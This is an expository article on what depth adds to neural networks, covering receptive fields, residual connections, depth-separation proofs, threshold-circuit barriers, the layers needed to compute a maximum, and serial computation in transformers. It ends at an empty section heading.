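# Depth in neural networks: what extra layers add, and what the features found in each layer can and cannot show

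## Layers, depth and features

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. It works in stages called layers, and each layer operates on the numbers that the previous layer produced. The "deep" in "deep learning" means only that a network has many layers. Most introductions to the field state that extra layers allow more complex computation, and give image networks as an example, stating that their early layers detect edges, later layers detect textures and parts of objects, and the last layers detect whole objects.

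### What a layer computes

A layer consists of units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. For a whole layer, the formula is h = f(Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, W the table of weights, b the constants, f the nonlinear function and h the layer's output. Training sets the weights by calculating, for each one, whether a small increase would raise or lower the network's error on a batch of examples, then moving the weight slightly in whichever direction lowers the error. This is repeated over many batches.

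Without the nonlinear function f, extra layers would add nothing to what a network can compute. If two layers leave out f, the first computes W₁x and the second computes W₂(W₁x), which equals (W₂W₁)x. Since W₂W₁ is also a table of weights, a single layer could compute the same result, and the same holds for a hundred layers. With ReLU, the layers no longer collapse into one. For example, two ReLU units and a third unit that adds their outputs can compute the V-shaped function |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which a single weighted sum of x cannot do.

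Neural networks need nonlinear steps because a weighted sum compared with a threshold can only divide the space of possible inputs in two along a flat boundary. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of deep learning for the journal *Nature*, give the example of the Samoyed, a white dog that looks rather like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses and places may differ at almost every pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose on similar backgrounds may differ at very few. A classifier that draws one flat boundary through raw pixel values cannot group the two Samoyeds together and exclude the wolf. The pixels must first be transformed, and a deep network learns this transformation, which engineers used to design by hand.

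Depth is the number of layers with weights, counting the output layer but not the input. Hidden layers are those between the input and the output layer, so a depth-3 network has two hidden layers and an output layer. Width is the number of units in a layer. A feature is a property of the input that a unit or combination of units responds to.

### Layers that read images

In a fully connected layer, each unit takes all of the previous layer's outputs as input. Most research on the features of image networks concerns convolutional layers, in which a unit takes input from only a small patch, often 3 × 3 positions, and the same weights apply at every place in the image. Sliding one such set of weights, called a kernel, across the image produces a channel, which is a map of where the kernel's pattern occurs. Researchers who refer to a "unit" in a convolutional layer usually mean a whole channel,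 since all the units in a channel respond to the same pattern, each at a different position. Many networks also contain pooling layers, which typically keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so the result changes little when a pattern shifts by a pixel or two.

A unit's receptive field is the part of the input image that can affect its value at one position. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an example with 2 × 2 kernels. A value in the first layer depends on four pixels. A value in the second depends on four first-layer values, whose overlapping patches cover a 3 × 3 block of pixels. In general, n layers of k × k kernels, moved one pixel at a time, give a field n(k − 1) + 1 pixels wide. Layers that subsample, for example by keeping only every second position, make the field grow by multiplication instead.

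Some of the progression from edges to objects follows from this wiring alone. *Should You Go Deeper?* (2021) points out that the receptive field sets an upper limit on the size of the features a unit can detect. Whatever the training data, a first-layer unit with a 3 × 3 window cannot respond to a face, because little more than an edge or a spot of colour fits in the window. The receptive field does not set a lower limit, so a unit near the output may still respond to a patch of fur even though its field is large enough for a face.

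The usable, or effective, field is also smaller than the formula gives. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much a unit's value changes when each pixel changes slightly. A pixel at the centre of the field can influence the unit along many more paths through the layers than a pixel at the edge. In a one-dimensional stack of 20 layers with two-weight kernels, the outermost pixel has one path and the central pixel has 184,756. Influence therefore follows a bell curve. The curve's width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows with the number itself, so the influential share of the field shrinks as layers are added. The derivation covers simplified networks, mostly without nonlinearities, but simulations gave a similar result, with a fitted growth exponent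 of 0.56 against the predicted 0.5. Luo and colleagues also found that training can enlarge the effective field.

### Residual connections

A deeper network can always reproduce a shallower one by copying its layers and having the extra layers pass their input through unchanged. It should therefore never have to do worse on the training data. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that deeper networks often had higher training error, which means the training procedure failed to reach a good solution that existed.

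Their remedy was the residual connection, which adds a block's input to its output. If x enters a block of two or three layers and F(x) is what those layers compute, the block outputs y = F(x) + x. The layers now have to learn only a correction to their input, and if no correction is needed, training can push their weights towards zero. It is less clear why plain networks fail. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) gives the familiar explanation that the error signals used in training become too small or too large as they pass back through many layers. He and colleagues thought shrinking signals were an unlikely cause in their own networks, because they had checked the signals and found their size reasonable. Residual connections have nevertheless become a standard building block.

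Residual connections make it harder to say what happens at a given layer. In a plain network, each layer receives only the output of the one before. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, wrote out the formula for a stack of residual blocks. With input x and two blocks f₁ and f₂, the output is x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)), so the second block receives the sum of the raw input and the first block's output. A network of n blocks has 2ⁿ routes from input to output, because a route can enter or skip each block. A unit in the fortieth block may be using something that the third block computed, so its position in the stack gives only the maximum number of processing steps behind its response.

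### What a single hidden layer can do

It would be natural to suppose that shallow networks simply cannot represent complicated functions. They can. Around 1989 George Cybenko, Ken-ichi Funahashi and a group around Kurt Hornik proved versions of what mathematicians call the universal approximation theorem. Take any continuous function g on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance ε > 0, however small. Then there is a number N, and there are weights, such that the sum

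a₁f(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_N f(w_N·x + b_N)

differs from g(x) by less than ε everywhere in the region. That sum is a network with one hidden layer of N units. Later work showed that the theorem holds for every continuous nonlinear function f that is not a polynomial, and ReLU qualifies.

The reason is easy to see with a single input. Two ReLU units combined with opposite signs make a ramp that rises and then stays level. A steep ramp is nearly a step, and a staircase of small enough steps can follow any continuous curve as closely as one likes. The theorem puts no limit on N, though, and N can become very large. The most obvious way to extend the staircase to many inputs is to divide each input's range into ten and place one bump in every cell. This takes 10 bumps for one input, 100 for two and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred, and even a small photograph has thousands of inputs. More efficient constructions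 exist for particular functions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them, and it gives no method for finding the weights.

Depth can also substitute for width. ReLU networks with n inputs and only n + 1 units per layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, provided they may have as many layers as they need. Since either unlimited width or unlimited depth is enough, the useful questions about depth are how many units a function needs at different depths, and whether training finds a deep solution that uses fewer units when one exists. Proofs of depth separation show that some functions need far more units at one depth than at a greater one. The trouble He and colleagues had with plain networks is a reason not to assume that training will find the deeper solution.

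### From cat cortex to edges, parts and objects

The idea that vision proceeds from simple features to complex ones is older than deep networks, and so is much of its vocabulary. *A computational theory of visual receptive fields* recounts that physiologists used "receptive field" first for areas of skin and then for areas of the retina. In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Small round spots, which strongly activate cells in the retina, got no response. *The life of the cortical column*, a history, reports that in 1958 they had been recording from one cell for hours when they slid a black dot into the projecting instrument and the cell suddenly fired in a burst. Cells in this part of the brain turned out to respond to lines and edges at particular angles.

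Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, sorted 303 cortical cells into two groups. The 233 "simple" cells had regions where light excited the cell next to regions where it inhibited the cell, and a bar of light had to fall at a particular place and angle. The 70 "complex" cells also needed a particular angle but tolerated shifts in position. To explain both types, Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a simple cell adds up signals from several earlier cells whose round fields lie in a row, and that a complex cell collects signals from several simple cells with the same preferred angle and slightly different positions. They inferred this mainly from the cells' responses and the way the cells cluster, without tracing the connections, and called the schemes "obviously tentative".

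In the paper, Hubel and Wiesel were more cautious than later accounts of their work. They pointed out that complex cells are in one sense less selective than the cells presumed to feed them, because their responses depend less on the position of the stimulus. They also had to find each complex cell's best stimulus by trial and error, and they warned that this can make a cell seem more or less complicated than it is. Describing a unit in an artificial network by the image that excites it most carries the same risk. Hubel and Wiesel only speculated about cells that respond to a whole form wherever it appears.

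Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, designed a network based on this speculation. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) describes alternating layers of S-cells, modelled on simple cells, and C-cells, modelled on complex cells. An S-cell detects a pattern, and a C-cell responds if any of several neighbouring S-cells does. The network has three such pairs of layers, and the receptive fields grow until the last C-cells cover the whole image. In Fukushima's example, the letter A, some S-cells in the first pair respond to the peak and others to the junctions where the crossbar meets the legs. An S-cell in the second pair responds only if these pieces are in roughly the right arrangement, and one C-cell at the end responds to an A anywhere in the image.

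In a simulation on 16 × 16 images, Fukushima presented the digits 0 to 4 twenty times each without labels, and each digit came to activate its own cell in the final layer. This showed that a hierarchy of parts can recognize shifted and somewhat distorted shapes. It could not show that learning discovers such a hierarchy, because Fukushima had fixed the alternating layers and the growing fields in advance and let learning change only the inputs to the S-cells. He also conceded that Hubel and Wiesel's model "does not hold in its original form", since some connections in the brain run directly from the earlier station to complex cells, bypassing the simple cells.

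Convolutional networks kept Fukushima's general plan and added training from labelled examples that adjusts all the layers together. By 2015 the hierarchy had become the standard way to explain them. LeCun and colleagues wrote in their review that first-layer features "typically" represent edges and that the second layer "typically" detects arrangements of edges. The third "may" assemble these into parts of familiar objects, and later layers "would" detect objects. The wording becomes more cautious in the later layers, but many retellings have dropped the caution. LeCun and colleagues cited no experiment in this passage, though Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus had already published pictures of what units in successive layers respond to. The review also connects the hierarchy to the structure of natural images, which it describes as edges that form motifs, motifs that form parts, and parts that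 form objects.

Neuroscientists still describe the visual system in similar terms. *Pooling strategies in V1 can account for the functional and structural diversity* describes a progression from edges in the first visual area to shapes and textures in a later one, and then to specific objects in an even later one. But *Wider Than the Sky* includes a complaint about the "deceitful clarity" of the whole scheme.

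### Three claims that travel together

Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021), in *Deep Learning for AI*, the lecture for their Turing Award, asked "Why depth?" and answered that deep networks excel because features in one layer combine in many ways into more abstract features in the next. They put this forward as a belief. It joins a claim about performance to a claim about mechanism, and a reader who has seen pictures of edge detectors and wheel detectors will readily supply another, about intelligibility. The three need separate names:

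- **Capability:** depth lets a network compute more with the same resources.
- **Composition:** trained networks use their depth to build complex features out of simpler ones.
- **Legibility:** those features are parts that people can understand.

A network's layers can build on one another, produce features that people recognize, and compute something a shallower network of the same size could not. Any of these can be true without the others. The hash functions that computers use to fingerprint files run through dozens of rounds, each working on the result of the last, but the intermediate values mean nothing to a human reader. A network with one hidden layer might contain a unit that matches a stored template of the digit 7, which anyone could recognize even though no simpler feature helped to build it. And a deep network might build its answer step by step even though a shallow one of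 the same size could have produced it just as well.

Proofs can show that a network with a given capability exists, but not that training will find it. To learn whether training exploits the advantage of depth, researchers have to train networks of different depths with the same number of parameters or amount of computation. Bengio and colleagues cite such evidence when they note that deep networks often generalize better than shallow ones with the same number of parameters, though a better score doesn't show how the network achieved it.

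Composition is the claim that simpler features in a trained network's earlier layers cause more complex features in later layers to respond. Finding edge detectors in the first layer and wheel detectors in the tenth is only weak evidence for this, because growing receptive fields would produce some of that order anyway, and a wheel detector might rely on texture instead of assembled parts. Stronger evidence comes from tracing the weights from the simpler features to the complex one, then switching the simpler ones off to see whether the complex one stops responding. Deleting or reordering whole layers is a cruder causal test, which should greatly reduce the network's performance if later layers depend on what earlier ones computed.

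Legibility depends on people as well as the network, so measurements of the network alone cannot establish it. Pictures and verbal labels provide candidate descriptions of a unit. A description passes the test if someone who has seen it can predict how the unit will respond to images that weren't used to produce it. Even a failure would need careful interpretation, because a network may store its features as overlapping patterns across many units, which is called superposition. A single unit can then be baffling even though the features themselves are simple.

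## What mathematical proofs say about depth

Mathematical proofs about depth concern only what networks can compute. A typical proof, called a depth separation, shows that a deep network of modest size can compute a particular function, while any shallower network must be enormous or make large errors. Some of these functions are fairly natural and others are very strange, so the assumptions behind each proof matter as much as the size of the gap between deep and shallow networks.

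### Folding a line

The clearest example comes from the computer scientist Matus Telgarsky, who published it in 2015. It needs only one input x, between 0 and 1, and a function called the tent map:

T(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½)

The two ReLU units give T a graph with two straight pieces. Up to x = ½, the second unit outputs zero and T(x) = 2x, so the graph rises from 0 to 1. Beyond ½, the second unit adds a slope of −4, which makes the total slope −2, and the graph falls back to 0.

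Applying the map to its own output gives T(T(x)). As x goes from 0 to ½, T(x) rises from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) traces a complete tent. As x goes from ½ to 1, T(x) falls back to 0 and T(T(x)) traces a second tent, which makes four pieces in total. Each further application doubles the number of pieces, because every piece covers the full range from 0 to 1 and becomes a tent. After k applications the graph is a sawtooth with 2^k pieces. A network can compute it with k hidden layers of two units each, so ten applications take 20 units and give 1,024 pieces.

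In a network with one hidden layer, each unit adds at most one bend to the output, at the point where the unit's weighted sum crosses zero. The sawtooth with 1,024 pieces bends 1,023 times, so a network with one hidden layer needs at least 1,023 units to produce it.

The same counting works at any depth. Suppose the outputs of some layer are all straight on the same intervals. A unit in the next layer adds them up, which gives a straight line on each interval, and ReLU can bend that line at most once, where it crosses zero. With w units in the layer, each interval splits into at most w + 1 parts. A network with L hidden layers of w units therefore has at most (w + 1)^L pieces. Width is the base of this expression and depth is the exponent, which is why a little depth can replace a lot of width. A sawtooth made by applying the tent map k² times has 2^(k²) pieces. To produce it, a network with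 only k hidden layers needs (w + 1)^k ≥ 2^(k²), so its width must be at least 2^k − 1.

Most of the saving in units comes from the first few extra layers. Applying the tent map five times makes a sawtooth with 32 pieces, which one hidden layer of 32 units can compute. Two such layers in succession produce the full 1,024 pieces. The table lists straightforward ways of building the same function.

| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Units in total |
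|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 32 | 64 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 |

Counting pieces shows that a network with too few of them cannot copy the sawtooth exactly, and a small extension of the argument shows that it cannot approximate the sawtooth well either. Every piece of the sawtooth crosses the height ½, while a network with 100 pieces can cross it at most 100 times. On most of the sawtooth's 1,024 pieces, the network therefore stays on one side of ½ while half of the piece lies on the other, so the average error cannot fall below a fixed amount. According to Telgarsky's general theorem, as stated by Krishnan and Mossel (2026) in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, for every k, some network of constant width with on the order of k³ layers computes a function that no network with on the order of k layers can approximate without about 2^k units. Safran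 (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, states the theorem with k² layers for the deep network, which agrees with the count above.

Few practical tasks require computing a function like the sawtooth. After ten applications, its slope alternates between 1,024 and −1,024, so moving the input by about a thousandth can take the output from 0 to 1. The theorem also compares a fixed number of layers with a growing number, so it cannot show what a fourth layer adds to three.

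### The value of one more layer

Eldan and Shamir (2015) proved in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* that one extra layer can exponentially reduce the width needed to approximate some functions. For every large enough number of inputs d, they constructed a function and a probability distribution over inputs such that a depth-3 network of width around d^4.75 computes the function. The expected squared error of any depth-2 network stays above a fixed positive constant unless the network's width grows exponentially with d.

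Their function is approximately radial, meaning that it depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin. A network with two hidden layers can approximate it easily. The first layer contains groups of units that approximate x₁², x₂² and so on, one group per input, and the sum of these squares is the squared distance. The second layer then computes a function of that one number.

With one hidden layer, each unit responds to a weighted sum w·x + b, so its output does not change when the input moves at right angles to w. Eldan and Shamir analysed this with the Fourier transform, which rewrites a function as a sum of waves with different directions and frequencies. The waves that make up a single unit's output all run along w, so they occupy one line in the space of possible waves. Weighting by the input distribution thickens that line into a tube, and a network with N units fills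 N tubes. At high frequencies, far from the centre of that space, N tubes of fixed thickness cover only about N·e^(−d) of all directions. A radial function spreads its waves evenly over every direction, so if it oscillates fast enough, the tubes miss most of it unless N is exponentially large. The argument does not depend on the exact shape of the nonlinear function, and the result holds for ReLU, for units that output 0 or 1 at a threshold, and for sigmoids, which are smoothed thresholds.

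The tube argument applies only to networks with a single hidden layer. As Safran recounts, for a decade nobody had an exponential separation between two fixed depths where the shallower network already had depth 3 or more. Safran's paper supplies one for every pair of neighbouring depths. For each k ≥ 2 there is a function with values between 0 and 1 that a depth-(k + 1) ReLU network of width at most Cd⁴ computes exactly, where C is a constant. Under a suitable distribution of inputs, any depth-k network of width up to

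2^d / (2d(k − 1))

has an expected squared error of at least 1/24, whatever its weights. With 40 inputs and k = 3, this means that a depth-3 network with two hidden layers of 6.9 billion units each still fails. For comparison, always answering ½ gives an error of 1/12 on this function, so the huge shallow network can at best halve the error of a constant guess.

The proof builds a series of hard functions, starting with a simple tent in one coordinate, which no single linear function approximates well. An added hidden layer then places 2^d small copies of the tent at the corners of a d-dimensional cube. In a shallower network, each unit in the first hidden layer switches between zero and positive output at a hyperplane. If no hyperplane passes through a copy, every first-layer unit is either off or linear across that copy. The first layer then merges with the second, just as two layers without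 a nonlinearity collapse into one, leaving a network with one fewer layer to compute the previous function in the series. Repeating the argument removes one layer at a time until a linear function must approximate the original tent.

The argument requires that no single boundary cut through many copies at once. An ordinary cube doesn't meet this requirement, because a plane along one face of a three-dimensional cube touches four of the eight corners. Safran therefore shifts the corners slightly, so that no hyperplane passes through more than d of the copies. In 40 dimensions there are about 1.1 trillion copies. The boundaries of a billion first-layer units can cut through at most 40 billion of them, less than 4 per cent, and the argument holds for the rest.

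Replacing width with depth takes far fewer extra parameters than replacing depth with width. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Width is Less Important than Depth in ReLU Neural Networks*, showed that a network only about five times as wide as its input can approximate any ReLU network of width n and depth L. The narrow network stores a whole layer's outputs as successive groups of digits in one long number, and uses Telgarsky's tent map to read the digits out when it needs them. It has on the order of n²L² parameters, apart from logarithmic factors, where the original has n²L. No comparable method can make every deep network shallow, because Eldan and Shamir's function is a counterexample. However, the narrow network needs many more layers, which must run one after another. If the original had a width of 1,000 and a depth of 3, the narrow network would have millions of layers.

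### What the hard functions have in common

Safran's small copies need sides of about 2^(−d³), up to a constant in the exponent, where d is the number of inputs, so that no hyperplane can intersect too many of them. To keep the function from being extremely steep, Safran then stretches the input space until the function is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its output never changes by more than the distance the input moves. More generally, the output of an L-Lipschitz function changes by at most L times that distance. The stretching moves all the inputs on which the error is measured exponentially far from the origin. With 40 inputs, the exponent is a constant times 64,000. Shrinking the inputs back to an ordinary size makes the slope exponentially large instead, as it is in the sawtooth.

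Krishnan and Mossel avoid extreme inputs altogether by letting every input be 0 or 1. Their function assigns a different prime number to each of n bits and multiplies together the square roots of the primes whose bits equal 1. With three bits and the primes 2, 3 and 5, the eight possible outputs are 1, √2, √3, √5, √6, √10, √15 and √30. A deep network computes the product one bit at a time. If a is the product so far, x the next bit and p its prime, the next value is

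ReLU(a − Mx) + ReLU(a√p − M(1 − x))

with M so large that it switches off whichever unit is wrong for the current bit. When x = 0 the result is a, and when x = 1 it is a√p. This takes n + 1 layers of constant width.

Krishnan and Mossel prove the limit on shallow networks by counting paths. For a given input, each ReLU unit either passes on its sum or outputs zero. The network's output is therefore a sum over the paths that run only through active units, with each path contributing the product of its weights. A network of depth D and width w has about w^D paths, so all 2^n outputs are sums of numbers from the same list of about w^D entries. By a classical theorem of number theory, none of these 2^n square roots is a combination of the others with rational coefficients. The list must therefore have at least 2^n entries, so w^D must be at least about 2^n. For 1,000 bits and depth 10, the width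 would have to be around 2^100.

This argument depends entirely on exact output. If only the first hundred binary digits of the product matter, a shallow network can add the logarithms of the square roots and exponentiate the sum. Krishnan and Mossel note that constant depth and polynomial size suffice for this. Real computers round their numbers, so the theorem provides little evidence about how deep a working network needs to be.

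Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, came closer to ordinary conditions. They described earlier results as often involving "contrived settings with complicated distributions and oscillatory target functions". They proved a separation between depth 2 and depth 3 in which the slope, the size of the input region and the required accuracy all stay constant as d grows, with inputs inside a ball of radius 1. Their function is a continuous version of the problem of deciding whether the number of positions where two lists of bits both have a 1 is odd or even. A depth-2 network cannot do better than a constant error unless its width or its weights are exponentially large. The distribution is still unusual, because nearly all inputs are close to an exponentially large set of isolated points.

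An unusual distribution is unavoidable. Daniel Hsu and colleagues proved that if the inputs are uniformly distributed over a cube, a depth-2 network of polynomial width can approximate any function with a constant Lipschitz bound to any fixed accuracy. The hidden layer's weights can be random, and only the output weights need adjusting. This works because a function that changes slowly consists mostly of low-frequency waves, and the number of such waves grows only polynomially with the dimension. The degree of that polynomial rises as the required accuracy becomes stricter, so the shallow network can still be very large in practice.

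Photographs are far from uniformly distributed, so this result does not favour shallow image classifiers. A grid of random pixels almost never looks like a photograph. There is also no particular reason to think that photographs resemble the isolated clusters in the hard distributions. The theorems show that the benefit of depth depends on the data, but they do not establish whether depth helps with natural images.

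### The threshold-circuit barrier

No one has proved that every additional layer brings an exponential saving for well-behaved functions on ordinary inputs. A proof would also solve problems about threshold circuits that complexity theorists have been unable to solve for decades. Threshold circuits are networks with inputs of 0 or 1 whose units output 1 if the weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise.

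Two ReLU units can imitate one threshold unit. If z is an integer, ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z) equals 1 when z is zero or more and 0 when z is −1 or less. Krishnan and Mossel use this to turn any threshold circuit into a ReLU network of twice the depth. Proving that a yes-or-no function is too hard for polynomial-size ReLU networks of a certain depth therefore also proves that it is too hard for polynomial-size threshold circuits of half that depth. Almost no such proofs are known for threshold circuits beyond very small depths.

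Gal Vardi and Ohad Shamir extended the connection to functions with real inputs and to approximation. According to Safran, their theorem applies when the function is bounded, most inputs lie within a polynomial distance of the origin, and some regularity conditions hold. Under those conditions, if ReLU networks of some fixed depth greater than k have an exponential advantage over those of depth k, where k is at least 4, then threshold circuits of some fixed depth greater than k − 2 must also have an advantage over those of depth k − 2. Proving such an advantage for ReLU networks at k = 4 would settle an old open problem about depth-2 threshold circuits with arbitrary weights.

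A more fundamental obstacle appears from k = 6 onward. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed in the 1990s that most known methods for proving that circuits are too weak to compute a function would also distinguish truly random functions from pseudorandom ones, which are easy to compute but designed to look random. Depth-4 threshold circuits can compute functions that cryptographers believe to be pseudorandom. If they are right, the usual methods cannot prove such limits for these circuits. Safran's hierarchy avoids the whole difficulty because its inputs lie so far from the origin that Vardi and Shamir's theorem does not apply. Safran thinks the most promising next step is to separate depth 4 from depth 3 under ordinary conditions, because doing so would not imply any major new result about threshold circuits.

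Researchers made progress on threshold circuits in 2026, but their bounds are polynomial, far smaller than these separations require. *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) presents a function of n bits that needs about n^2.5 units at depth 2. The best earlier bounds had stayed below n² for a decade. In September, *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM∘THR and THR∘THR* (Nag, 2026) proved a lower bound of nearly n³ on the number of connections. Both results concern functions that may themselves take exponential time to compute.

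For sigmoid units, *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) gives a separation between depths 2 and 3 for parity, the question of whether the number of 1s among n bits is odd. A depth-3 network can compute parity with a number of connections proportional to n, whereas a depth-2 network needs nearly n². Both figures assume weights of moderate size and a clear gap between the outputs for yes and no. Parity is a much more natural function than a sawtooth or a function made of exponentially many tiny tents. The saving is a factor of roughly n, which is useful but far smaller than an exponential saving.

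Claims about which problems in this field remain open now need a date. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, reported that OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts in one night in October, solving 372 major open problems, including the unique games conjecture in complexity theory. In November, *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* still described the understanding of threshold circuits as "very incomplete".

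### How many layers does a maximum need?

The function that returns the largest of n numbers has taught researchers to be careful about what seems obviously to need depth. For two numbers, one hidden layer is enough:

max{x₁, x₂} = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The first two terms add up to x₁, and the third adds the difference if x₂ is larger. For n numbers, a network can take the maximum of each pair in the first hidden layer, pair up the results in the second, and continue until one number is left. This takes log₂(n) hidden layers, rounded up.

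One hidden layer cannot compute the maximum of three numbers exactly. The graph of max{0, x, y} has creases along three half-lines that meet at the origin. A single ReLU unit has a crease along a full straight line, with the same change of slope everywhere on it, and adding up such units can never produce a crease that stops partway. In 2021 Christoph Hertrich and colleagues conjectured that comparing numbers in pairs, round by round, computes the maximum of n numbers with the fewest possible hidden layers for every n. ReLU networks compute exactly the continuous functions made of finitely many flat pieces, and every such function is a combination of maxima. A bound on the depth needed for the maximum of d + 1 numbers is therefore also a bound for all such functions of d inputs.

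The conjecture is false in general, though it looked sound for several years. Christian Haase and colleagues proved it for networks whose weights are whole numbers. Egor Bakaev and colleagues then found a network that computes the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers, where the tournament needs three. Rueß and colleagues extended this to twelve numbers in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026). They also used their network as a building block to handle many more numbers at each greater depth.

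| Hidden layers | Tournament | Bakaev and colleagues | Rueß and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 numbers | 5 numbers | 12 numbers |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 72 |
| 4 | 16 | 29 | 432 |

Rueß and colleagues found their networks by computer. The first hidden layer computes maxima of pairs, and the second takes the larger of two sums of such maxima. They searched for a weighted combination of many of these blocks that equals the maximum of all the inputs. Since the maximum does not depend on the order of the inputs, it is enough to check inputs sorted from smallest to largest, where the maximum of any pair is the one that comes later. On sorted inputs, the requirement becomes a list of linear equations, which require all the bends to cancel and what remains to equal the last number. Wang and Basu (2026) independently used a similar method in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU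 networks* and got as far as eight numbers. Their system had 20 equations and 131 unknowns for five numbers, and 21,953 equations and 193,623 unknowns for eight.

These solutions give little idea of why they work. *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (Myrisiotis, 2026) gives a clearer one for six numbers, also found by computer. It places the numbers at the corners of a hexagon. Twelve times their maximum equals twice the sum of the maxima of each pair of neighbouring corners, with 39 absolute values added or subtracted. Because the formula is symmetric, a reader can rotate the hexagon until the largest number sits at a chosen corner, then follow the cancellations by hand.

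The resulting network has 17 units in its first hidden layer and 41 in its second. A tournament of six numbers has a third hidden layer but needs only 17 units in total: nine for the three pairs, five to compare two winners while carrying the third along, and three for the final. Nobody knows the smallest possible two-layer version, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it illustrates how the new constructions save layers by adding units.

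The number of layers needed also depends on the kind of weights. Gennadiy Averkov and colleagues proved that networks whose weights are finite decimals need at least about log₃(n) hidden layers for n numbers, which is more than two for ten to twelve numbers. The networks of Rueß and colleagues use other fractions, and the weights in Myrisiotis's hexagon are multiples of 1/6, which has no finite decimal expansion. Computers store weights as binary fractions, all of which are finite decimals, so a stored network cannot reproduce the ten-number result exactly, but it can come close enough for any practical purpose.

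Wang and Basu point out that nobody knows of a function made of flat pieces that needs more than two hidden layers when width is unlimited. Rueß and colleagues conjecture that two always suffice, the opposite extreme from the 2021 conjecture. Even if they are right, extra depth would still save units. Safran proved this with a function of d inputs that has 2^(d−1) points where the creases meet as they do in max{0, x, y}. In a depth-3 network, which has two hidden layers, each of these points must lie on the boundary of some first-layer unit. Otherwise the first layer would be linear near that point, and the second would have to produce the crease pattern alone, which a single hidden layer cannot do. Safran arranges the points so that no hyperplane contains more than d of them. The first layer therefore needs at least 2^(d−1)/d units, or 13.7 billion for 40 inputs, while a depth-4 network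 of polynomial width computes the function exactly. The inputs fill an ordinary cube, and the function's slope is moderate. The theorem covers only exact computation, however, and a much smaller depth-3 network might approximate the function very closely.

### Serial steps in transformers

Depth has a more concrete meaning in the transformer, the architecture that language models use. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, every position takes a weighted average of information from other positions and passes the result through a small fully connected network. All positions do this at the same time, so a transformer with 50 layers performs 50 rounds of computation one after another, and a longer text adds work within each round without adding rounds.

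Some problems seem to need more rounds as they get longer. Suppose a text lists a series of swaps among five cups and asks where each cup ends up. The obvious method is to follow the swaps in order, which takes twice as many steps for a list twice as long. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers, as long as the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. Complexity theorists widely believe, but have not proved, that such circuits cannot solve the cup problem for lists of every length. If they are right, no such transformer of polynomial width can either. Like the barrier for ReLU networks, this limit depends on what threshold circuits can do.

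A small increase in depth removes the limit. Any two consecutive swaps can be replaced by one rearrangement of the cups, so a network can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A list of 1,024 swaps takes ten rounds. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can do this if their number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. The method works for every problem that can be solved by reading the input once from left to right with a fixed amount of memory. The same growth in depth is enough to tell whether a chain of links connects two points in a graph, since each round can double the length of the chains already found. A transformer of fixed depth would need a width that grows faster than any polynomial, again assuming the conjecture about threshold circuits.

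Because logarithms grow slowly, the limit is much less restrictive in practice. A million swaps take 20 rounds. Each round may take several layers, but a model with a hundred layers could in principle handle very long lists. This does not show whether a trained model uses its layers this way.

A language model can also gain serial steps without more layers by writing out intermediate results. It produces one token at a time, and each new token is added to the input for the next. If the model writes down the position of the cups after every swap, each pass through the layers handles only one swap, and the number of passes grows with the list. Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) shows that the gain depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input. If it grows only logarithmically, the gain is slight. If it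 grows in proportion to the input length, transformers of fixed depth can solve the cup problem and others like it. With a polynomial number of steps and a small change to the architecture, they can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

A written step carries less information forward than a layer does, so the two are not fully interchangeable. One layer passes thousands of numbers to the next, but a result from the last layer can return to the first only as a written token, which holds at most about 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The positions of five cups fit into a token or two, but an intermediate result that fills a whole layer would take many tokens to write out.

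## Training networks of different depths

In the proofs above, a mathematician chooses the weights, but in practice training has to find them. The usual method is gradient descent, which lowers the error in small steps. It bases each step on the gradient, a list of how steeply the error changes with each weight. A network can have enough layers to compute a function and still never learn it, because the gradient at the random starting weights may contain no useful information about the solution.

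### Functions that gradient descent cannot find

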